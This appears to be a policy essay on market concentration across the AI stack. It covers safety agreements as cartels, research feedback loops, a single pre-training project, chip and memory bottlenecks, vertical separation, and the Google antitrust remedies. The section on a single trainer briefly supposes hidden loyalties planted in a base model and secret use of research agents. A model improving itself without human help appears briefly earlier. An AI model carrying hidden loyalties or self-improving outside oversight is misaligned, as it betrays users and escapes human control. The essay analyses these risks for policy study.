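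Technical cooperation can become a restriction on competition. In Europe, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, from the French news site Clubic. AI developers could similarly agree on a common safety standard and then refuse to exceed it.

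A slowdown could reduce the risk of decisive capability if it held back the leading developer and outsiders could verify the developer's compliance. Its rivals would have time to catch up, and none of them would need to race. But an agreement that held everyone to the same pace would preserve the leader's advantage. It would also give the participants a reason to coordinate on other matters, such as government contracts, where their independence is valuable. Vipra and Korinek recommended in 2023 that regulators clarify which safety agreements they would allow while guarding against cartels. To protect independent vetoes as well, regulators would need to exclude decisions about customers and government demands from these agreements.

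Regulation that accompanied the exemption could also reduce the number of developers. An audit that cost $500 million a year would add less than 2 per cent to a $30 billion budget, but it could equal a small developer's entire budget. Audit requirements that grew with a developer's spending would avoid much of this problem.

Separation might make agreement easier by leaving a few similar companies that only developed models. The 2026 proposal offers little evidence either way, because leaders at two integrated companies responded differently. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it.

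### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Korinek and Vipra describe another way for one developer to pull ahead, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A company with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader keeps moving further ahead. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and its owner ends up with a large monopoly.

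A developer that stays six months behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability. Suppose two developers progress at the same speed until their models become good enough to double the speed of research. The leader reaches that point first, and over the next six months makes as much progress as would previously have taken a year. When the follower reaches the same point, it is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If research speed doubled again later, the gap would double again.

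The six-month lag of open models is therefore less reassuring once AI does more of the research. The calculation assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's discoveries. A follower that can learn from published research or the leader's released models may catch up, but competition has already made developers more secretive. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results and to give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, though they note that this could create safety risks.

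Separating cloud from models would let the leader keep its internal model, but it could slow the loop if an independent cloud sold rivals computing power that an integrated company would have kept for its own research. A leader with higher revenue might still outbid its rivals for that computing power, in which case equal access would require limits on how much any one developer could buy.

### A single trainer that may not sell

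One proposal in the debate over centralising AI accepts a natural monopoly in pre-training, the most expensive stage, where the basic model is trained, and tries to limit the harm. A single project would pre-train the model for Western countries and test it for catastrophic risks. It could build AI agents to help with its own research, but it could not sell anything. More than five companies would adapt the basic model for particular uses, build products and sell access to them.

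This would separate pre-training from sales, unlike any of the three cuts between chips, cloud and models. It would also avoid paying several times for the same training. In the earlier example, if pre-training accounted for $20 billion of each developer's $30 billion, a single trainer would save $60 billion a year. The trainer could not charge users monopoly prices or use their money to lobby politicians. Western companies would have no reason to race one another at pre-training, although a race with other countries could continue.

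The trainer would still have access to the most capable model before anyone else, and its research agents might be the best in the world. A ban on sales would not stop its leaders, or a government that controlled them, from using those systems secretly. Any hidden loyalty that the trainer put into the base model would also carry over into every seller's products. The ban therefore addresses only part of Forethought's concern about a single frontier project.

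Giving every seller the basic model as soon as training ended would reduce the trainer's head start, and independent auditors could watch how the trainer used its own agents. But these measures would require the trainer's owner, which might be a government, to accept checks on itself.

Reinforcement learning could also cause development to concentrate again. If Goldstein and Salib are right that most progress now comes from it, the sellers would spend heavily on computing power and practice environments as they competed to improve the basic model, and one of them could become dominant. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving reinforcement learning to the single trainer too, but the trainer would then control nearly everything that makes a model capable. Goldstein and Salib warn against letting one organisation direct innovation, because even leading experts disagree about how AI will progress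 and several companies need to test different ideas.

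## Chip-making monopolies that a split would leave in place

All AI developers need advanced chips, and a few companies control most of the steps in making them. Separating two layers of the AI stack would not change this, because it would change who owns the businesses without adding a competitor to either layer. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Nvidia had 62.5 per cent, Google 25.4, Amazon 4.6, AMD 4.1 and China's Huawei 3.2, which gives an HHI of about 4,600. If a law made Google and Amazon sell their chip businesses, the new owners would start with the same shares, so the HHI would initially be unchanged.

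### Concentration by layer

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculated or collected an HHI for each layer of the AI stack from public sources as of July 2026 (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Where a source groups small participants together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares, so each score is a minimum. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The last column is 10,000 divided by the score, which is the number of equal-sized participants that would produce that score.

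| Layer | What the shares measure | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Usage on one platform, by company | 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue, by company | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Market share, by company | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share, by company | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
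| Advanced packaging | Market share, by company | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Sole supplier | 100% | About 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium | Output, by country | 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises steeply between the cloud and the chip factory, and Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on AI's least concentrated layer. But the paper is a single-author preprint, and the rows measure different things. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, so it misses everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. The cloud figure uses revenue rather than computing capacity. The gallium figure measures concentration by country, and China's output may come from many companies.

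Whether concentration is measured by company or by country matters most for models. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the developer's country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations 68, which gives an index of roughly 4,000, still more than twice the agencies' threshold. Model development therefore looks competitive to a customer choosing a supplier, but much less so to someone worried that a government could command all the developers in its territory.

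### Why a second supplier is hard to create

Designing an AI chip takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD. Designers replace their chips every one or two years, so a late rival may be competing with a product that is about to be replaced. Customers who switch also have to move their software, and AMD says its programming tools and Nvidia's "are not directly interchangeable". Nvidia kept a gross margin of 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports, even though several of its largest customers design their own chips.

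How dominant Nvidia looks depends on which chips are counted in the market. Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which alone would give a concentration index of almost 7,400, far above the 4,600 from Epoch AI's shares. Epoch AI's figures include the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own clouds, but they are rough too. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most ranges is about twice the bottom.

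China's experience shows that a state can create a second supplier. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) says that Nvidia shipped 34 per cent of the AI accelerators sold there in the first half of the year and Huawei 28 per cent, after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales and Beijing promoted domestic chips. Those are shares of chips sold, and Huawei's global share of computing power is far smaller.

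High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Its three makers take business from each other. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows SK Hynix's share falling from 64 to 50 per cent in the year to mid-2026 while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33, so the concentration index has slipped to about 3,900. China's CXMT, a potential fourth maker, has about a tenth of the wider memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because the main new factories will not start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

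Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one unit. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processors with eight stacks of memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, connects them through a thin layer of silicon called an interposer. Each generation is harder to produce. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the chip before it, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

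Intel offers an alternative that uses small bridges instead of a full interposer. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays Taiwanese analysts' estimates that Intel could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028, about a sixth of the 260,000 expected for TSMC. That might be enough for one or two large customers but not for the whole industry.

Manufacturing the processors takes even more capital. The OECD cites estimates that TSMC holds more than 60 per cent of contract chip manufacturing and about 90 per cent for the most advanced chips. Samsung is second, and Intel has reportedly begun making its most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. A new factory also takes years to build.

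The lithography machines in those factories come from ASML. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither has commercialised extreme-ultraviolet lithography. An entrant would have to reproduce ASML's network of suppliers as well as its machines. ASML has bought the company that supplied its light sources and owns 24.9 per cent of a Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

Gallium, at the far end of the chain, has nearly the highest score in the table, but its current supply might be easier to replace. Refiners can recover it as a by-product from aluminium ore, which contains tiny amounts of it. Akimitsu says that Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate material in making aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. A second supplier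 therefore needs extra equipment at existing refineries and a guaranteed buyer, so that Chinese producers cannot put it out of business by cutting prices. Rare earths are harder to replace because China processes 90 per cent of them and the alternative magnets are about a tenth as strong.

A monopoly over a mineral also works differently from one over chips. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. If gallium were 0.01 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 0.1 per cent to that cost, and buyers would hardly notice. But if the supplier stopped selling, production would stop once stocks ran out.

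### How a bottleneck becomes power

In a shortage, the supplier decides who gets how much. Suppose four developers each order 40,000 chips and only 100,000 are available. An equal division gives each developer 25,000. If the supplier instead fills one order in full and divides the rest equally, that developer gets 40,000 chips and each rival gets 20,000. The supplier has given one developer twice as many chips as any rival without raising its price or openly refusing anyone.

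Advanced chip-making capacity has been scarce throughout 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive called its packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit has recently gained some. Morgan Stanley expects packaging capacity to shift from Nvidia towards AMD in 2027, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25 per cent, though TSMC has not confirmed its price plans. TSMC's allocation decisions look like ordinary responses to customers'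 orders, but they affect how quickly each chip designer, and every developer that depends on it, can expand.

Large buyers can also reserve scarce supply years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) attributes most of the increase to memory. A smaller chip designer may have a good product and still be unable to deliver it, because the factories and memory makers have already promised their output to Nvidia.

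Nvidia can choose which of its customers to favour. Some need its financial backing to buy its equipment, according to Observer, and Libnanews puts Nvidia's conditional agreements with specialist computing companies at up to $32 billion. If separation drew new cloud companies into the market, some of them might need Nvidia's backing to get started.

A supplier can refuse to sell to a customer, but the further upstream the supplier is, the longer a refusal takes to have an effect. If ASML turned down a foundry's next order, the foundry could keep printing chips on the machines it had, at least until it needed spare parts. Upstream suppliers are also poorly placed to know who ends up using the chips. Even Nvidia, which sells the finished product, may not know. An opinion column in Observer cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

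A government can also use a bottleneck in its territory. Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state with authority over the centre of a global network can cut off its adversaries and collect information about everyone who uses the network. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Governments get more of this power from making law than from owning shares. The US government's 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, for example, came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board.

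### Blocking and commanding

ASML could stop every company from building its next advanced factory, but it could not use that to overpower a government because it has no data centres, frontier model or chips to train one. It has blocking power, meaning it can keep others from gaining a capability, but not commanding power, which means having the capability itself. TSMC is closer to commanding power because it makes the processors, but it would still need designs, memory from other companies, data centres and a model.

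Nvidia is the chip company closest to being able to use its market position to gain a lead in AI. It designs the chips, publishes its own models and has stakes in a cloud company and two frontier developers. If it kept its best chips, it could in principle build up a large lead in compute. But it would give up most of its income, which included $107.6 billion from data centres in a single quarter, and it would need sites and electricity on an enormous scale. Separating chips from models would close this route by taking away Nvidia's model business, but would leave its share of the chip market unchanged.

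Blocking power becomes more dangerous when its holder cooperates with someone who can use the capability. A chip supplier that served one developer and refused its rivals could give that developer a decisive lead, even if the supplier built no models and the two had no common owner. ASML's stake in the French developer Mistral is a small example of a tie that all three cuts would leave in place. ASML could do little to favour Mistral, however, because it sells machines to foundries, which make chips for many developers.

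### Concentration or separation

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sees the main competition risks in AI upstream. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said he was more worried about chips, electric power and construction. He feared that existing monopolies could squeeze developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint. His concern is market power, and part of his list does not fit Akimitsu's scale, which gives electricity no index because the difficulty there is delay. New US power plants typically wait about five years to connect to the grid.

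Ferguson's agency could act against Nvidia, an American company. But Akimitsu argues that merger review cannot create a second maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines or reach a foreign state's refineries, so governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy. If that is right, a law that split Google but left TSMC and ASML alone would address the smaller problem.

These bottlenecks may also make power harder to concentrate. The companies that control them are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so no single owner or government controls the whole chain. A plotter who needed new chips would depend on all of them. If there were one supplier each for lithography, manufacturing, memory and chip design, and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to help, all four would agree only 6.25 per cent of the time. Monopoly strengthens this check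 because a plotter refused by ASML has no other supplier of the lithography machines.

This protection works better against a company than against the US government. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all rely on American military support, so their suppliers might not refuse a request backed by Washington. The supply chain is also becoming less spread out across countries. TSMC now makes advanced processors in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, and it reportedly plans to add packaging in Arizona. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States from 2028. These moves make the chip supply less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but they also bring more of the chain under one government.

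The reassuring reading also holds only if suppliers treat the leading developers alike, which no separation rule requires. Equal-access rules for chips, like those Narechania and Sitaraman propose for the cloud, would come closer to requiring it, especially if they banned exclusive deals during a shortage and made suppliers disclose to a regulator how they divided their output. Washington could impose such rules on Nvidia, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation to impose them on TSMC, and Taiwan might prefer to decide for itself which customers TSMC serves.

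## The cost of separating custom chip design from model development

A law that separated chips from models would make Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI choose between designing their own chips and developing models. The cost depends on how much a company gains from doing both, and on how much of that gain two independent companies could achieve by contract.

### What chip and model teams decide together

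One joint decision is how the chip stores numbers. In a 16-bit number, some bits set the range (how large or small the number can be) and others set the precision. The usual format gives 5 bits to range and 10 to precision. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Google's engineers decided neural networks need range more than precision, so the 2017 TPU used 8 bits for range and 7 for precision.

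Shorter numbers let a chip do more arithmetic per second. Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, can do about 2,300 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. The training version of the next TPU adds 4-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer benefits only if its model still gives good answers with the shorter numbers, so the model team has to test the format and may have to change how it trains the model.

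How much memory a chip needs depends on the size of future models. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip reads the parts of the model it needs from memory. Ironwood holds 192 gigabytes and can read about 7,300 gigabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes about 26 milliseconds. A model that filled the memory and used all of it for every token would give a single user about 38 tokens a second, however fast the chip could do arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that each TPU generation has put more emphasis on memory capacity, bandwidth and efficient inference.

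Frontier models run on many chips at once, so designers also have to plan the links between them. Google's eighth-generation TPUs come in two versions, one for training and one for inference. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says Google designed both with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. He says engineers gave the inference chip enough on-chip memory for the working data that reasoning models keep while they answer, and designed its network around the way those models pass data between chips.

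Engineers also need a compiler, the software that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. Google has used the same compiler, XLA, with every training TPU, so its model developers do not have to start again with each new generation of chips.

The hardest part is forecasting what models will need. Jouppi and colleagues say that designing, making and installing a chip takes two to three years, during which models can change completely. Google began using its 2017 TPU before its researchers had published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers now account for 74 per cent of the work on Google's training TPUs, and the chip's basic layout has not changed. Engineers also adapted a component meant for recommendation systems to help chips exchange data while they train Transformers.

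Google's record only partly supports the case for common ownership of chip design and model development. Google did well by building a flexible chip before anyone knew what it would run, and an independent designer could do the same. But an independent designer would find it harder to get early and candid information about the next model.

### The evidence for a gain

Google's Vahdat claims that the new inference chip does 80 per cent more work per dollar than Ironwood. NAND Research's *Google Cloud* reports Google's claim of about 2.7 times better price-performance for the training chip. Both figures compare a TPU with its predecessor, so they include improvements in manufacturing and memory that other chip designers can also buy. They do not show how much Google gained by also owning Gemini.

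SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44 per cent less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 and has about 10 per cent lower peak performance, according to ServerNews' Russian news report *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*. On those figures, each unit of peak performance is about 38 per cent cheaper (0.56 ÷ 0.90 = 0.62). SemiAnalysis attributes much of the saving to profit margins. Google pays a margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, but Nvidia's margin is higher and covers the whole system.

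OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño, the company's inference chip, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI ran the tests on a public SemiAnalysis benchmark with three open models. Nvidia's GB300 does 20 to 25 per cent more work per chip package, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, but its rated power is twice Jalapeño's.

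The amount of computing a chip does per watt matters because many data centres cannot get more electricity. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) relays an argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that rival chips would be too expensive even if they were free. A data centre with a fixed power supply that chose chips half as efficient would have half as much computing to sell.

SemiAnalysis checked some of the Jalapeño tests at OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, as Shan, Xie, Nanos and colleagues (2026) caution in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin system a fairer comparison, and put Jalapeño ahead of it in output per megawatt but about level in output per dollar, although Jalapeño ran without a speed-up technique that Rubin used. Broadcom's chief executive has claimed a cost improvement of roughly 50 per cent over standard AI GPUs, but Jacobs noted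 in *OpenAI debuts Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip* that nobody had yet tested the chip independently. Jalapeño also cannot train models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*).

Two of the three test models came from other companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a close fit with OpenAI's own models cannot explain the chip's results on those two. Shan and colleagues reject the idea that OpenAI specialised the chip for its own models. OpenAI says the advantage grew when it ran its own frontier models, but those tests were internal. The published results suggest that general knowledge of how language models work helps a chip designer a great deal, and a designer can gain that knowledge without owning a frontier developer.

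Owning a chip programme does not guarantee a good chip either. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have not succeeded, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's.

### The cost of a second profit margin

Even if separate companies designed equally good chips, separation could raise prices by adding a second profit margin. Suppose each unit of an AI service needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and the developer has no other costs. Users buy more as the price falls, according to P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity.

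A monopolist that makes both the chip and the model earns a profit of (100 − Q − 20) × Q. This is highest when Q is 40, so it charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

Now suppose two monopolists, a chip company and a developer, replace it. The chip company charges the developer a price w for each chip. The developer treats w as its cost and sells (100 − w) ÷ 2 units. The chip company therefore earns (w − 20) × (100 − w) ÷ 2, which is highest when w is 60. The developer then sells 20 units at 80. The chip company earns 800 and the developer 400, for a total of 1,200. Users pay a higher price and get half as much, and both companies could have earned more.

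Competition and better contracts change the result. In the table, the benefit to users is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| Arrangement | Chip price | Price to users | Quantity | Combined profit | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | Internal | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two successive monopolists | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
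| Two competing chip makers, one developer | 46.7 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 1,422 | 356 |
| Many competing chip makers, one developer | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Successive monopolists with a fixed fee | 20 plus fee | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

The third row assumes that each chip maker chooses its output taking its rival's as given. Competition among developers would also remove the second margin. A single chip maker would still charge 60, but developers would pass the chip on at that price, and users would again buy 40.

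The fixed fee works because the developer pays only 20 for each extra chip and so has no reason to restrict sales. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both companies at least as well off as under simple pricing. A contract for 40 chips at a total price of 1,600 to 2,000 would have the same effect and closely resemble a take-or-pay contract.

A chip shortage can also keep the double markup from raising prices. If TSMC could supply only 20 chips, the integrated monopolist would also sell 20 units at 80, so separation would change who received the profit but not what users paid. While chip-making capacity is as tight as it was in 2026, the double markup is therefore a weaker argument against separation than in normal times.

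### When integration helps users

An integrated company may also use its own product when a rival's would be better. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem between a model developer and a company that builds applications on its model. It assumes one developer and one application company, a rival developer that enters in the second of two periods, and no change in the models' underlying quality. It also assumes that the application company learns to adapt a model at lower cost by using it.

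A merger removes the fee one company pays the other, but the merged company must keep using its own model even if a rival's is cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger raises both profit and welfare when learning by use is strong enough, and can lower both when it is weak.

Their theory does not cover chips, but developers also learn to program a chip by using it. That experience may be becoming less valuable. OpenAI says its engineers used its coding tools to get three open models, which it had not planned for, running well on Jalapeño within two months. If AI makes it this easy to move models between chips, developers gain less from staying with one chip, and the welfare case for integration is weaker. Google also avoids some of the cost in the theory because its cloud offers Nvidia's GPUs alongside TPUs.

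*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models another cost of integration, in which a company that controls AI inference gives rivals worse service than its own products. It puts the resulting loss from Google's products at $25 billion to $65 billion a year, but presents these figures as illustrations because there is little research on how slower AI affects productivity.

### Joint design across company boundaries

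Separate companies already design AI chips together. Broadcom co-designs the TPU and TSMC manufactures it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip around its plans for future models, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks, according to OpenAI and Broadcom (2026). They say the chip went from initial design to the final version for the factory in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team, which is still fast.

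Amazon and Anthropic are a clearer case of separation, because the chip designer and the frontier developer are different companies. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium as well as on TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. It worked with Amazon throughout 2025 on Project Rainier, a cluster of a million chips. These reports describe the scale of the partnership but give no measured saving from Trainium, so they are better evidence that the arrangement works than that it is efficient. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, which may make both companies more willing to share their plans.

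Google's customers provide the broadest evidence. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, Google rents out TPUs in its cloud, sells them for use in customers' data centres, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone. TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October 2026 Oracle said it would offer them too, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI intended to buy some. By December, Google expected to find more partners to sell its chips, according to Sina's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026).

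These sales show that a chip designed around Gemini is useful to Gemini's competitors, but not that outsiders influence the next design as much as Google DeepMind does. Most of the purchases are also still to come. Alphabet's finance chief expected to record only a small part of the revenue from TPU sales agreements by the end of 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*.

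A law could preserve much of this cooperation by letting a developer specify a chip that an independent company designs, owns and sells. Lawmakers would have to decide how detailed the specification could be. If OpenAI's engineers could still choose the number formats, memory and network, OpenAI would control the chip's design much as it does now. If OpenAI could only publish a list of requirements, the chip company would have to guess more about what OpenAI's models need.

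A separate chip company would also have to spend years on a design that might suit only one buyer, so it would want a long purchase commitment or a stake in the developer. The developer would want guaranteed supply and a promise that the chip company would not share the developer's plans with rivals it also serves. Broadcom, for example, already works on chips for both Google and OpenAI. Such contracts would lower the cost of separation, but they would also restore some of the dependence that separation was meant to remove, and they could make a company like Broadcom a new point of concentration.

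### What the cut would do to power

Separating chip design from model development could slow frontier work at Google and OpenAI, at least while they negotiated new contracts. Anthropic, which has a chip team but no chip of its own, would lose much less. If Google or OpenAI were in the lead, the slowdown would give rivals time to catch up, but if Anthropic were, separation could widen its lead.

Developers outside Google might gain from a separation. An independent TPU company would not own Gemini, so it would have no models of its own to favour when chips were scarce. It might also sell chips faster. According to ServerNews, SemiAnalysis blames Google's bureaucracy for slow sales and says that a customer can wait up to three years between first discussions and a general service agreement.

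Separating chip design from model development could weaken Nvidia's challengers. A new chip needs buyers before its software is mature, and an integrated company can be its own first buyer. Google used TPUs in its own services and cloud for about a decade before it began selling them directly in 2026, a change reported in CNA's *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports*. An independent chip company might struggle to find such a patient customer. ServerNews relays SemiAnalysis's view that specialist cloud companies Nvidia has invested in, such as CoreWeave, have a strong reason to avoid rival chips.

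The TPU business may now be large enough to survive as a separate company. Morgan Stanley expects it to bring in $84 billion in 2027, according to ServerNews. That is less than Nvidia earned from data centres in a single quarter of 2026. Amazon's chip business is smaller, and Jalapeño has no outside customers.

Based on Epoch AI's figures for shares of the computing power shipped in spring 2026, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, is about 4,600. If a break-up caused Google's former chip business to lose half its sales to Nvidia, the HHI would rise to about 5,900. If the new company instead took ten percentage points of market share from Nvidia, the HHI would fall to about 4,100.

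AI that writes chip software could help independent chip companies compete with Nvidia. Shan and colleagues suggest that CUDA may no longer protect Nvidia from competition, given how quickly OpenAI got new models running on its own chip. But OpenAI relied partly on an internal version of its coding tool. An independent chip company would have to buy similar tools from a frontier developer, so it might still depend on the companies it had just separated from.

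Nvidia would lose less from separation than its challengers would. Owning both layers lets Nvidia optimise its Nemotron models for its chips, according to TechTalks, but those models are a sideline. Google and OpenAI would give up chips that compete with Nvidia's main business.

The proposal by Narechania and Sitaraman would avoid much of this risk, because it could leave the TPU with Google Cloud and Jalapeño with OpenAI. Google Cloud would remain a guaranteed customer for the TPU after losing Gemini. Gemini's new owner would have to rent computing power, but it could choose between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia would still face competition from both the TPU and Jalapeño.

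## User data and distribution channels outside the chip, cloud and model layers

If lawmakers made all three cuts, Apple would still decide which AI answers when an iPhone owner speaks to Siri. Google could keep Gemini, its search engine, Chrome and Android together as long as it gave up its chips and data centres. The cuts do not reach the channels above the model layer: operating systems, browsers, search engines, office software, app stores, assistants such as ChatGPT, and the repositories from which programmers download models. The proposal by Narechania and Sitaraman would not reach them either, because it lets one company own both models and applications.

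### How a channel owner keeps its users

Many people never change their phone's default settings. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, as Kshirsagar (2026) notes in *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*. Google would have little reason to pay so much if users readily changed the setting.

Using a product also produces data. When people skip the first search result and click the third, the company learns which page answered the question, so the most popular search engine has the most to learn from. This feedback matters less for training AI models, as Goldstein and Salib argue. But an assistant that can read its user's email, calendar and files can give better answers than an equally capable model that cannot, and a user who switches has to start again.

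Bundling extends a company's hold on customers from one product to the next, because those who depend on its office software will probably try the assistant that comes with it. The owner of an app store or repository can also influence which products people find by reordering its search results.

### The Google remedies

Google's two US monopoly cases show how courts treat this kind of control. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive or nearly exclusive default agreements. According to the California Lawyers Association, the agreements covered Apple, Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T, Samsung and Motorola, and shut rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo out of the main distribution channels.

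In September 2025 Judge Mehta rejected the government's requests for a sale of Chrome and a possible later sale of Android. He instead banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and other products, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Google Dodges Breakup In Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine*. Those products include the Gemini app. Google must also share some search data with "qualified competitors", according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, and supply search results that rivals can show in their own services.

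Google may still pay for default placement if the contract is not exclusive. State enforcers asked the appeals court in October 2026 to ban the payments (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). They argued that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Mehta refused to order a sale on the legal ground that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions. He also wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", according to Fortune (2025), and he saw chatbots as a long-term threat to search. His legal objection did not depend on AI, although MLex presents AI as the one key reason Google kept Chrome.

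AI companies may benefit from the search remedies, within limits. In November 2026, the technical committee overseeing the remedies told Mehta that Google could supply search results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", or basing a model's answers on those results (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An AI company could then display Google's results but not build its own answers from them.

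The other case concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google had illegally tied its ad server, which websites use to manage their advertising space, to AdX, its exchange for selling that space. The government wanted Google to sell AdX. In an opinion unsealed in September 2026, Brinkema called such remedies "neither realistic nor needed" and instead ordered changes in Google's conduct that will last six years.

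Google has to end the tie and give rival ad servers bids from AdX on the same terms as its own ad server. For each advertisement, it must also give websites a file that shows the competing prices, any adjustments and why the winner won, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, staff and source code.

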